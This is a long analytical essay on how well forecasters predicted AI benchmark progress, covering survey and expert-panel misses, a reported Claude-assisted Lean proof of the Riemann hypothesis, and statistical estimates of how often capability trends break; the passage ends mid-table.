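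Forecasts have improved since 2021 mainly in their central estimates. The Hypermind entrants expected the MATH record to rise by only 0.7 in log-odds in about ten months. The AI Digest's respondents expected rises of 1.1 on Cybench and 1.5 on OSWorld in a year, so large gains no longer surprised them. Their ordinary errors were not especially small, and their miss on Cybench was larger in log-odds than either of Hypermind's misses on MMLU. None of the survey's misses was as large as the one on MATH (1.94), but five questions from a single year are too few to show that such misses have become rarer.

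Two of the outcomes are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores come from rather different tests.

### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The later group knew of the jump OpenAI had reported on FrontierMath.

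The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right, but the separate medians of people who answered before and after the o3 announcement were less accurate. Epoch AI reports that the median before o3 was about 30% below the outcome and the median after it about 10% too high. If those are percentage points, as seems likely, the two medians were about 11% and 51%. On that reading, the first was too low by 1.7 in log-odds, nearly as large a miss as that of Hypermind's entrants on MATH, and the second was too high by 0.4. The accuracy of the combined median depended a good deal on how many people happened to answer before and after the announcement.

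The second group probably made too much of a single result. Epoch's own analyst did too, expecting in May 2025 that the record would clearly pass 50% by December and considering even 75% a reasonable forecast. The starting figure of 24% was also misleading, because it came from OpenAI and the question resolved on Epoch's measurements, where o3 never scored above 18.7%. Respondents who added a year's progress to 24% therefore started too high.

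### Why did forecasters miss Cybench?

The final Cybench score came from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic ran. The median forecast of 62% corresponds to about 24 tasks, so it was about eight tasks too low.

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely mistakes in the explanations. Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores because a strong result on a hacking benchmark would bring unwelcome scrutiny. That might have been a good reason to lower a forecast of the highest published score, but it doesn't apply when an evaluator tests a model directly.

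Some respondents applied the same argument to OpenAI's risk levels, which the company then used to rate how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium in 2025, a 65% chance that the autonomy level would do the same, and a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks would rise from medium to high. All three happened. If they were independent, these forecasts implied about a 12% chance of that, so they were not badly wrong. But the CBRN increase, which respondents considered the least likely, was also the most serious. Respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with CBRN weapons, and Epoch thinks that GPT-5.2 met this condition.

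### Did the stated ranges hold?

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, but fewer than 40% of those who answered the benchmark questions did. If these intervals were well calibrated, about 80% of them should contain the outcome.

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
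| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |

Across all five benchmarks, about 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the share that should have. The OSWorld figure may be based on an earlier outcome of 66.3%, which Epoch later corrected. By comparison, the 90% intervals in both of Hypermind's MMLU forecasts missed the result.

The 684 intervals all concern the same five outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence than 684 independent forecasts would be. Slightly different results that year could have made hundreds of them miss together. They also provide little evidence about tail weight, because an 80% interval leaves a 10% chance on each side but doesn't show how far outside it the respondent thought the score could fall.

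The respondents were less well calibrated on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their 80% intervals contained it. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch calculates that even from a better one, revenue growing two to three times a year would have reached at most about $19 billion.

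### Forecasts that were too high

Some well-informed forecasters overestimated benchmark progress in 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, registered her predictions on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She later found that they were somewhat too high for nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 alone raised the record most of the way to its final score. Her revenue prediction was much too low. She notes that this reverses the usual view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

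Staff of the AI Futures Project, who expect very fast progress, had a similar record. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 and did worst on SWE-bench Verified, where he expected scores to rise further than they did. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, where they also expected too large a rise. All three did well on Cybench, where the crowd was too cautious.

The whole crowd's forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. The median was 88%, but the record reached only 80.9%. Many respondents argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-curve, and that developers were working hard on this one. Both points were sound, but an S-curve gives a poor forecast near the top if the analyst puts the ceiling in the wrong place. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so the median forecast required a single model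 to solve all of those and a few more.

The AI Futures Project made a bolder forecast in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario that described month by month how AI might develop as companies used it to automate their own research. The project later estimated that actual progress had been about 65% of the predicted pace, then revised this to about 75%. At those rates, progress falls three to four months further behind the scenario each year. That is a modest error for a forecast many readers had found extreme, although the project was grading its own work. Because the scenario gives a single path with no range around it, nobody can calculate how surprised its creators should have been by the slower pace.

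Survey respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast higher scores one year ahead than the other respondents did, but were about as accurate. The others did slightly better, by a margin well within chance. Knowing whether a forecaster expects superhuman AI soon therefore does little to help an evaluator choose whose forecast to use for the next model.

### An expert panel that was usually too low

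The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a more prominent group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of frontier AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

In the first three waves of an expert survey, conducted in 2025, the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier, so AI has almost certainly reached 75% on the first three tiers as well, about four years earlier than forecast.

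The survey's fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

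A reader of the article objected that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the question, the four best models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those that AI had already solved. The objection makes the result less surprising, but it is still a surprise. A model with a true success rate of 14% on such problems would solve five or more of 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several competing models would do so is higher. Five out of 15 is compatible with true rates from roughly 15% to 58%. However, the experts were forecasting the record, and a small test with new problems every quarter gives models many chances to set a record by luck. The experts should have allowed for that even if they were right about capability.

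In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

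That was still not above the experts' median, but it accounted for most of the growth they had expected for the rest of the year. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, roughly the rate before progress sped up in 2024. A forecaster who assumed a doubling every five months would have predicted 4.8 hours. The experts seem to have extrapolated the older, slower trend, an error they could have avoided by fitting the trend to recent models only.

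The panel's medians don't show how much the experts disagree. Across the questions in the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in forecasts to the uncertainty that individual experts stated and 51% to differences between experts. An evaluator who adopted a typical expert's own spread would therefore have a standard deviation about 30% smaller than that of the whole group's views. Pooling everyone's distributions gives a wider prior than using the median expert's own distribution, but it does not correct a centre that is too low.

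### How are the forecasts for 2026 doing?

The AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and accepted answers until 25 January. Its questions resolve at the end of the year, but Ajeya Cotra published her own forecasts, and some can already be compared with events.

She expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from a record of 154 to 169, based on a rate of 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, and the trend line Epoch AI fitted that month reaches about 170 at the end of December. Her forecast for METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May, so her forecast looks reasonable or slightly low. She had foreseen that it would be difficult to check, since she put her 80th percentile at a time horizon too long for METR to measure.

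Cotra was less successful with mathematics. She listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of 2026, including writing from scratch a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and in October it released 706 significant results at once, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra had expected to be right on about four of her five items, so one failure is within her stated uncertainty. But almost all forecasts for mathematics underestimated progress, and their errors were far larger than those of forecasts for the general index.

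### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis provides a rare test of long-range forecasts, because people had been predicting the date of a proof for years. It was also an obvious choice before the event. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. However, it is a single problem rather than a benchmark, with no score between failure and success, so it has no trend to break from.

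Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Some of the zeros lie at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis states that all the others have real part 1/2. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward.

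#### What the computer checks established

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and he published it only in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A successful check shows that the argument proves the statement in the file, but people still have to check that the statement is the right one and that the file contains no extra assumptions.

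The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the proof without errors and obtained the same exported file. Volunteers then isolated Mathlib's statement and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Finally, several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

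Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran a separate check and found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). His check also covered a more general result, the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which include the zeta function. That result does not extend to all L-functions.

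These checks make an error very unlikely because, as Understanding AI points out, the proof could be wrong only if every checking program had an undiscovered bug. People will need longer to understand the proof. By 2 December no journal had published a human-readable account, and the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A forecasting question about whether a correct proof exists is therefore already settled, but one that requires a peer-reviewed paper may stay open for years.

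#### Who found the proof?

Alpöge describes a collaboration in which Claude did the hardest part. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, using a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says he chose the overall approach, which combined two ideas that had worked together in a toy problem and replaced the calculus technique with a chain of transformations known as theta lifts. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied many further steps, and Alpöge wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me".

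The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he also admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The Lean checks don't show who contributed what, so we have only Alpöge's word for that, and his employer, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq the same week, stood to benefit if Claude's contribution looked large. His admission makes the account more believable, since mathematicians rarely volunteer that they don't understand parts of their own proof. It remains unclear how far Claude would have got without a specialist to choose the approach.

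There may also be a second proof, in a manuscript of about 940 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on without AI and had shown to other mathematicians months earlier. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced it hours after Alpöge's release. According to thezvi, Masullo says the manuscript is far from ready and has a number of problems. If the proof is correct, people would have solved the problem at about this time without AI, and part of the error in forecasts of a late date was about mathematics rather than AI.

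#### What forecasters had said

The earlier forecasts are scattered over several platforms, and many came from very few people. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* stood at 58% in January 2025, which was a good forecast. In November 2025, forecasters gave AI a 38% chance on another Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). The same page showed the median dates from related questions, including December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis.

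Prediction markets were less pessimistic. In February 2026, a tiny market shown in Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave a 20% chance to a proof by humans and AI together and 3% to one by AI alone. The market's rules require publication in a prestigious journal, which would lower the probabilities. In June, Coinrithm, a site that collects market prices, listed a 42% chance on Manifold that an AI program would resolve the hypothesis before 2035.

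| Date | Forecasters | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Metaculus, 182 people | Another Millennium problem solved before 2028 | 58% |
| 2025 | Expert panel of Murphy and colleagues | AI solves or substantially helps to solve one by 2040 | 60% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 61 people, on the page of isinlor | Date of the next Millennium solution | September 2031 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 21 people, on the page of isinlor | Date of a Riemann proof | December 2059 |
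| February 2026 | Market shown by Mantic, 16 traders | Riemann proof by 2028, by any route | about 25% |
| June 2026 | Manifold, 85 people, listed by Coinrithm | AI resolves Riemann before 2035 | 42% |

Several later forecasts are known only second-hand. thezvi reports that Metaculus predicted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as late as July 2026, and in about 2035 just before the proof was announced. thezvi also notes that many Metaculus users do not update their predictions. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" for the Riemann hypothesis 35 days before the proof appeared.

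When a result comes early, a forecast's median date may look more wrong than it is, because the forecast also leaves some probability for early dates. If forecasters thought a proof equally likely in each coming year, a median 34 years away, as in November 2025, implies a probability of about 2% for the first year. On the same assumption, a median of 2035 implies about 1% for the last six weeks of 2026, and the expert panel's 60% by 2040 implies about 8% for the period up to November 2026. The event was therefore only mildly surprising under the experts' forecast, even though it came more than 13 years before their deadline. It was far into the early tail of the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis.

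The direction of the revisions is harder to excuse. If the reports are right, the Metaculus date became about 24 years earlier in 12 months and was still much too late. Forecasters who use new evidence fully should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go. These forecasters saw repeated evidence of progress, from the unit distance conjecture to the 706 results in October, and apparently revised too little each time. An evaluator who updated fully after each result would have been less surprised in November. thezvi says this was true of him, because earlier advances in mathematics had already shifted most of his expectations.

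After the proof, some people seem to have overcorrected. Traders had put the chance that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be solved before 2028 at 5%, and within a week they raised it to more than 50%. thezvi thinks that 5% was too low and that the new price is an overreaction. Forecasts for FrontierMath had also gone from far too low to somewhat too high after o3.

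## How often do breaks occur once all the cases are counted?

Roughly 7% to 11% of new records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have been breaks, but the data are compatible with any rate from under 1% to about 26%. The range is wide because there are few records. The estimate also depends on how an analyst defines a break and whether two jumps with the same cause count once or twice.

### Why famous jumps can't give a rate

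To calculate the base rate of breaks, we need to divide the number of breaks by the total number of results, and a list of famous jumps provides only the first number. o1 on the AIME and Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 are on the list because their scores were striking. Nobody keeps a similar list of releases that matched the trend. The list of jumps would be the same even if a hundred other benchmarks had progressed smoothly over the same two years.

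The best-known historical survey has the same problem. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found a substantial discontinuity in 20 of 38 technological trends, but the researchers say they mostly investigated cases that looked likely to be discontinuous, so the rate for technology in general is probably far lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* put the rate at 32%. In the discussion of that estimate, a commenter who had worked on such an investigation compared the two sets of cases. Three of the seven clear candidates in both had turned out to be discontinuous, which suggested that 32% was too low. But those seven were broad categories that had seemed promising from the start, so the commenter concluded that the base rate was probably much lower than three in seven.

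### Three possible denominators

To calculate the rate of breaks, an analyst has to list the occasions when a break could have occurred. At least three such lists are possible for AI, and they give very different rates.

| Denominator | Occasions | Breaks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between index records | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Resolved forecasts with a published distribution | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| Benchmark-years, famous benchmarks only | about 12 | 3 | 25% |
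| Benchmark-years, a broad set of benchmarks | about 76 | at least 3 | at least 4% |

#### Steps between index records

Epoch AI marks 23 models in its September table as record-setters, which gives 22 steps. Thirteen of the models are reasoning models and ten are not. Five of those ten came out after o1-mini and set records only among models without reasoning, so an analyst interested only in the overall frontier would drop them and have 17 steps. Either way, the two breaks are the steps to o1-mini and to o1.

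This list is the cleanest of the three, because a model qualifies by setting a record of any size. But it leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, the step up to GPT-4, and any jump on a single test by a model that did not set an index record, such as Opus 5's on ARC-AGI-3.

#### Resolved forecasts

Counting forecasts comes closest to the definition of a break, because each forecaster stated a spread in advance. Four sets of forecasts, 15 in total, have published outcomes that can be checked this way: Hypermind's four benchmarks in 2022, its forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2023, four AI questions in the persuasion tournament, and the AI Digest's five benchmarks for 2025. If a break is a result that fell outside the forecasters' 90% interval or that they gave less than a 5% chance, four of the 15 qualify: three of Hypermind's six, and olympiad gold, which the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance. The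 tournament's experts gave it 8.6%, so using their forecasts instead would reduce the total to three. Well-calibrated forecasters would expect one or two.

The 27% share reflects forecasters' bias as much as AI progress, since the misses on MMLU came mainly from central estimates that were too low. An evaluator who has corrected that bias should expect fewer breaks. The list also omits every jump for which nobody published a forecast distribution, apparently including o1's on the AIME and Opus 5's on ARC-AGI-3.

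#### Benchmark-years

A benchmark-year is one benchmark followed for one year, during which its frontier score either breaks from trend or doesn't. This unit suits an evaluator who has a threshold on a particular test, but nobody has compiled a full list of benchmark-years. The AIME, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI benchmarks together have roughly a dozen before saturation, nearly half of them from ARC-AGI-1. Three single-model jumps on these tests are reasonably convincing breaks (o1 on the AIME, o3 on ARC-AGI-1 and Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3). That gives a rate of about 25%, but from a biased sample, since people chose to talk about these benchmarks because of the jumps.

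A broader set would resemble Ho and colleagues' 38 benchmarks. If each is useful for about two years, three breaks in 76 benchmark-years would be a rate of about 4% per benchmark-year. This is a minimum, because nobody has searched the less famous benchmarks for breaks. The estimated rate differs by a factor of six between the two sets. Counting by benchmark-year also leaves out abilities that no benchmark measures, and it counts a general advance once for every benchmark it affects.

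Electronics has a better record of this kind. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records to track component specifications such as memory clock speed. Each data point is a capability-year, meaning one specification in one year, and they include it only if at least 40 products have a value. They count an advance when the frontier rises by more than about 26% over the previous usable year. In the 29 specifications they studied most closely, 77.8% of runs of advances lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the total gain on average.

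Those figures describe how concentrated progress is once an advance has begun. They don't give the chance that one will begin, and an advance of 26% may be in line with a fast trend. The data set is also selective, because the wider sample of 204 specifications includes only those that had changed by at least about 40%. But M'Hamdi and Jeong fixed their unit, their cutoff and their conditions for inclusion, and a count of AI benchmarks could do the same.

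No such count of AI breaks seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest work is *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026), which covers 385 AI tasks and 10,439 algorithms, along with eight other fields from superconductors to Formula 1. Yin and Wang count every new record, however small, and measure the wait between records in attempts instead of months. Their data could support a count of breaks, but they do not fit a trend to the scores or measure how often records departed from it.

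### Several jumps with one cause

The jumps of late 2024 were not independent. Between September and December, scores rose sharply on the AIME, ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath, and the ECI had its two largest increases. All five jumps involved OpenAI's first reasoning models. Counting them as five separate breaks would make breaks seem common, when they may reflect only one important change in method that affected results on many tests.

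"One event" may not be exactly right either. Epoch AI points out that several related changes happened within the same few months: models began to write out their reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning after the initial training, and models used more computation on each answer. A forecaster who had updated on o1-mini would also have been surprised by o1. It therefore makes sense to calculate the rate for both one event and two.

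Records are also dependent in less dramatic ways. Yin and Wang found that in all nine fields, long waits between records tend to cluster together, as do short ones. The variance in the number of records grows roughly with the square of the mean, whereas if records were independent it would be no larger than the mean. Doubling the average number of records therefore doubles the typical spread, while under independence it would raise the spread by only about 40%. As a result, a handful of fields or years can be very unrepresentative, and a formula that treats each step as a separate trial gives intervals that are too narrow.

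Results can also be dependent because the same people measured them. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled 71 quantitative findings about AI progress and traced 52 of them (73.2%) to METR's time-horizon programme. The squares of each source's share add up to 0.542, and the inverse of that is 1.85, which means the collection is about as concentrated as one drawn equally from slightly fewer than two sources. Costa describes the collection as an audit sample, so the exact figure doesn't carry over to other data. The ECI is a more extreme case because every step comes from one index and one statistical fit. A flaw in a heavily weighted benchmark could distort several steps at once.

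The steps without a break aren't independent either. The 11 overall records after o1 all came from reasoning models and appear to fall on a single line. They are good evidence that progress within one paradigm is fairly regular, but weaker evidence about how often new paradigms arrive, which matters most to an evaluator worried about the next break.

### The calculation

Two breaks in 22 steps is 9.1%, but a sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty about the underlying rate. A standard way to express it is to start from the Jeffreys prior, a Beta(½, ½) distribution that in effect adds half a break and half a non-break to the count, so that a small sample never implies that breaks are impossible or certain. After *k* breaks in *n* steps, the distribution for the rate is

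Beta(*k* + ½, *n* − *k* + ½), with mean (*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1)

Two breaks in 22 steps therefore give Beta(2.5, 20.5). If o1-mini and o1 are counted as one event, their steps merge, leaving one break in 21 steps and giving Beta(1.5, 20.5). The table also includes the same calculation for overall records only.

| Count | Distribution | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 22 | Beta(2.5, 20.5) | 10.9% | 1.9% to 26.1% |
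| 1 in 21 | Beta(1.5, 20.5) | 6.8% | 0.5% to 20.2% |
| 2 in 17, overall records only | Beta(2.5, 15.5) | 13.9% | 2.5% to 32.7% |
| 1 in 16, overall records only | Beta(1.5, 15.5) | 8.8% | 0.7% to 25.7% |

The means differ by a factor of two, but the width of the intervals matters much more. The top of the interval is about 14 times the bottom with two breaks in 22, and about 39 times with one in 21. The record is consistent with a break rate of 2% or 20%, but not with the one in a million that a normal distribution fitted to the ordinary steps would imply.

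Four of the 15 forecasts were breaks, which gives a mean break rate of 28% with an interval from 10% to 52%. This range is higher than the earlier ones but overlaps with them. It should be even wider, because the calculation treats the Hypermind misses as independent when they share a cause.

Release schedules affect any rate per step, so a rate per year is a useful alternative. The period from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is 3.24 years. If it contained one break, the equivalent calculation for events over time gives a mean of 0.46 breaks a year. The 95% interval is 0.03 to 1.44, or from one break every 30 years to one every eight months.

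### Moving the cutoff

All these figures count two steps as breaks, which requires a cutoff between 3.2 and 6.0 ECI points. Anyone who chooses a cutoff in that range now does so knowing that no step falls within it. An analyst who had to choose before seeing the data might reasonably have chosen one outside it.

| Smallest step counted as a break | Breaks in 22 steps | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 points | 1 | 6.5% |
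| 4 points | 2 | 10.9% |
| 3 points | 3 | 15.2% |
| 2.5 points | 5 | 23.9% |
| 2 points | 9 | 41.3% |

A cutoff of 2 points is too low because it is close to the median step between overall records. A cutoff of 3 points is defensible and would add GPT-5.5 Pro, whose step of 3.16 exceeds it by much less than the measurement error. Counting shortfalls as breaks would add Claude 3 Opus, which fell about as far below the expected gain as o1-mini rose above it. Upward breaks matter more for capability thresholds, but an evaluator who needs the whole distribution has to count shortfalls too.

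Setting a rule in advance avoids hindsight bias. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a threshold for AI companies of progress at least five times as fast as a fixed baseline for at least three months. They tested it on Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic's best score had risen by 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year, compared with a baseline of 16.4. The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos Preview does not count as a break. (Starting from a more recent Anthropic model gives 3.29, but over only two months.) Anthropic's own policy at the time referred to a doubling of the rate of progress, provided that AI had plausibly caused it. Mythos Preview meets the numerical condition, since its ratio is above 2.

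If we apply the five-times rule to the industry-wide record, with an old rate of 6 points a year, there are no breaks. The fastest stretch of three months or more was from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to o1 in December, at 25.7 points a year, or 4.3 times the old rate. But a forecaster in early September 2024 would have measured the old rate as 2.3 points a year. The fastest stretch was 11 times that rate, and even the steady 14 points a year since then is more than five times it. If the baseline stayed fixed at 2.3, a single lasting change of slope would therefore keep counting as a break.

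Ho and colleagues set their cutoff for an acceleration at a doubling of the rate of progress. In the real data, they found that the rate rose by a factor of 1.95, so by their rule the history contains no acceleration, but with a cutoff of 1.9 it would contain one.

The number of breaks found in the history of technology depends just as much on which cases are included. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and another five that clearly added between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trend was so unclear that the departure didn't seem remarkable. The total is therefore 10, 15 or 63. The size of a break also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear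 or exponential trend. But the British warships used for comparison had been growing in size more like a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Formal statistical tests leave less room for judgement within a single series. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' research judgement with that of human experts, reports a break at GPT-5.2 in one of its measures. When the measure is plotted against the ECI, two lines fit it much better than one (p = 0.003). This is strong evidence of a break in one series, but it doesn't show how often breaks occur across series. If researchers test many series and mostly publish the ones that bend, significant breaks will be common in the literature even if most series don't have them.

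### How often do scores follow a smooth curve?

Another way to measure regularity is to check how often performance on a particular task follows a scaling law. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, its training data or its training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Researchers fit the formula to small models and extend it to larger ones, much as an evaluator extends a trend over time.

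Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They counted scaling as predictable if performance followed a straight line after they transformed the loss, and 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met that standard. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, was very noisy, showed no trend, or followed a steep S-curve that is hard to extrapolate from its early part.

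The remaining 61% is not a rate of breaks, because it includes noisy and trendless tasks, which have no trend to break from. Only the steep S-curves resemble the jumps that worry evaluators. The comparison is also limited because the models were small and Lourie and colleagues plotted scores against loss instead of release date. They looked at all the models in an experiment, while a frontier record includes only the best score so far, so it never shows a decline. A task that looks irregular across small models could still have a smooth record over time, because developers work on the weak points until the score rises.

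The classification also depends on the set-up. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, which used similar training data but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Performance on Commonsense QA rose and fell in one study but scaled cleanly in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in the second study only because the models tested there covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look regular in a better experiment, and some of the 18 regular ones might look irregular in a different set-up.

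Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found more regularity by describing about 100 public models by a few underlying capabilities instead of by size. Several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly then followed smooth S-curves that could be predicted from smaller models. GPT-4's performance as an agent could also be predicted from simpler benchmarks. So a jump on one test may be quite predictable for someone who already knows the model's general capability. That doesn't help an evaluator who has to state a prior before seeing any results, because general capability is then the main unknown.

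*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that carefully chosen metrics remove some but not all of the irregularity. It also cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to capability when the training data stay the same. The largest surprises, such as Minerva's and o1's, occurred when developers changed the training method. Scaling studies that hold the method fixed are therefore little help in estimating how often such changes occur. They do show that results on single benchmarks are often irregular even when the method stays the same, which is a reason to make the prior for a single benchmark wider than the prior for the general index.

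## How can a record of breaks be turned into a tail weight?

An evaluator can turn a record of breaks into a tail weight in several ways. Applied to the steps between record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), these methods give a chance of 0.4% to nearly 6% that a result will land more than 6 points above the trend. There are too few steps to show which figure is right, so the answer depends heavily on assumptions that the evaluator should state.

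### Fitting a Student-t to past surprises

The most direct method is to collect past surprises and find the Student-t distribution that fits them best. For a surprise *d*, measured from the centre of the forecast, the density is

f(d) = (c(ν)/s) · (1 + d²/(νs²))^(−(ν+1)/2)

The scale *s* sets the width of the middle, ν sets the weight of the tails, and c(ν) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Multiplying the densities of all the surprises gives the likelihood, which measures how well a given ν and *s* fit the data.

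The 17 steps from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 give a small dataset of surprises, each measured as the step's actual gain minus the gain expected at Epoch AI's growth rates. The two largest are −5.5 ECI points for Claude 3 Opus and +5.3 for o1-mini, and the other 15 lie between −2.0 and +2.3. Strictly, an analyst should divide each surprise by the forecaster's stated spread. If that spread was the same every time, dividing by it changes *s* but not ν, so we can leave the surprises in ECI points.

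For each ν, the table gives the best scale, the likelihood at that scale as a share of the highest likelihood, and the chance of a future result far above the forecast.

| ν | Scale *s* | Relative likelihood | More than 6 points above | More than 10 points above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.93 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.00 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
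| Normal | 2.3 | 0.59 | 0.4% | 0.0005% |

A ν of about 4 fits the data best, but only by a small margin. The observed surprises are only 1.1 times as likely under ν = 3 as under ν = 10, although a 10-point surprise is 18 times as likely under ν = 3. Even the normal distribution fits tolerably well, because widening its scale to 2.3 points accommodates the two large surprises.

More data would narrow down ν only slowly. If the true ν were 3, each new surprise would on average multiply the odds in favour of ν = 3 over ν = 10 by about 1.04. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 77 surprises, or roughly a decade at the recent rate of about seven records a year.

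#### What one outlier does

The estimate of ν also depends on where the record begins. The 17 steps leave out the step up to GPT-4, of roughly 13 points. If we count it as a surprise of +12, the best ν falls to about 2.

| Surprises included | Best ν | Likelihood of ν = 3 divided by likelihood of ν = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | about 4 | 1.1 |
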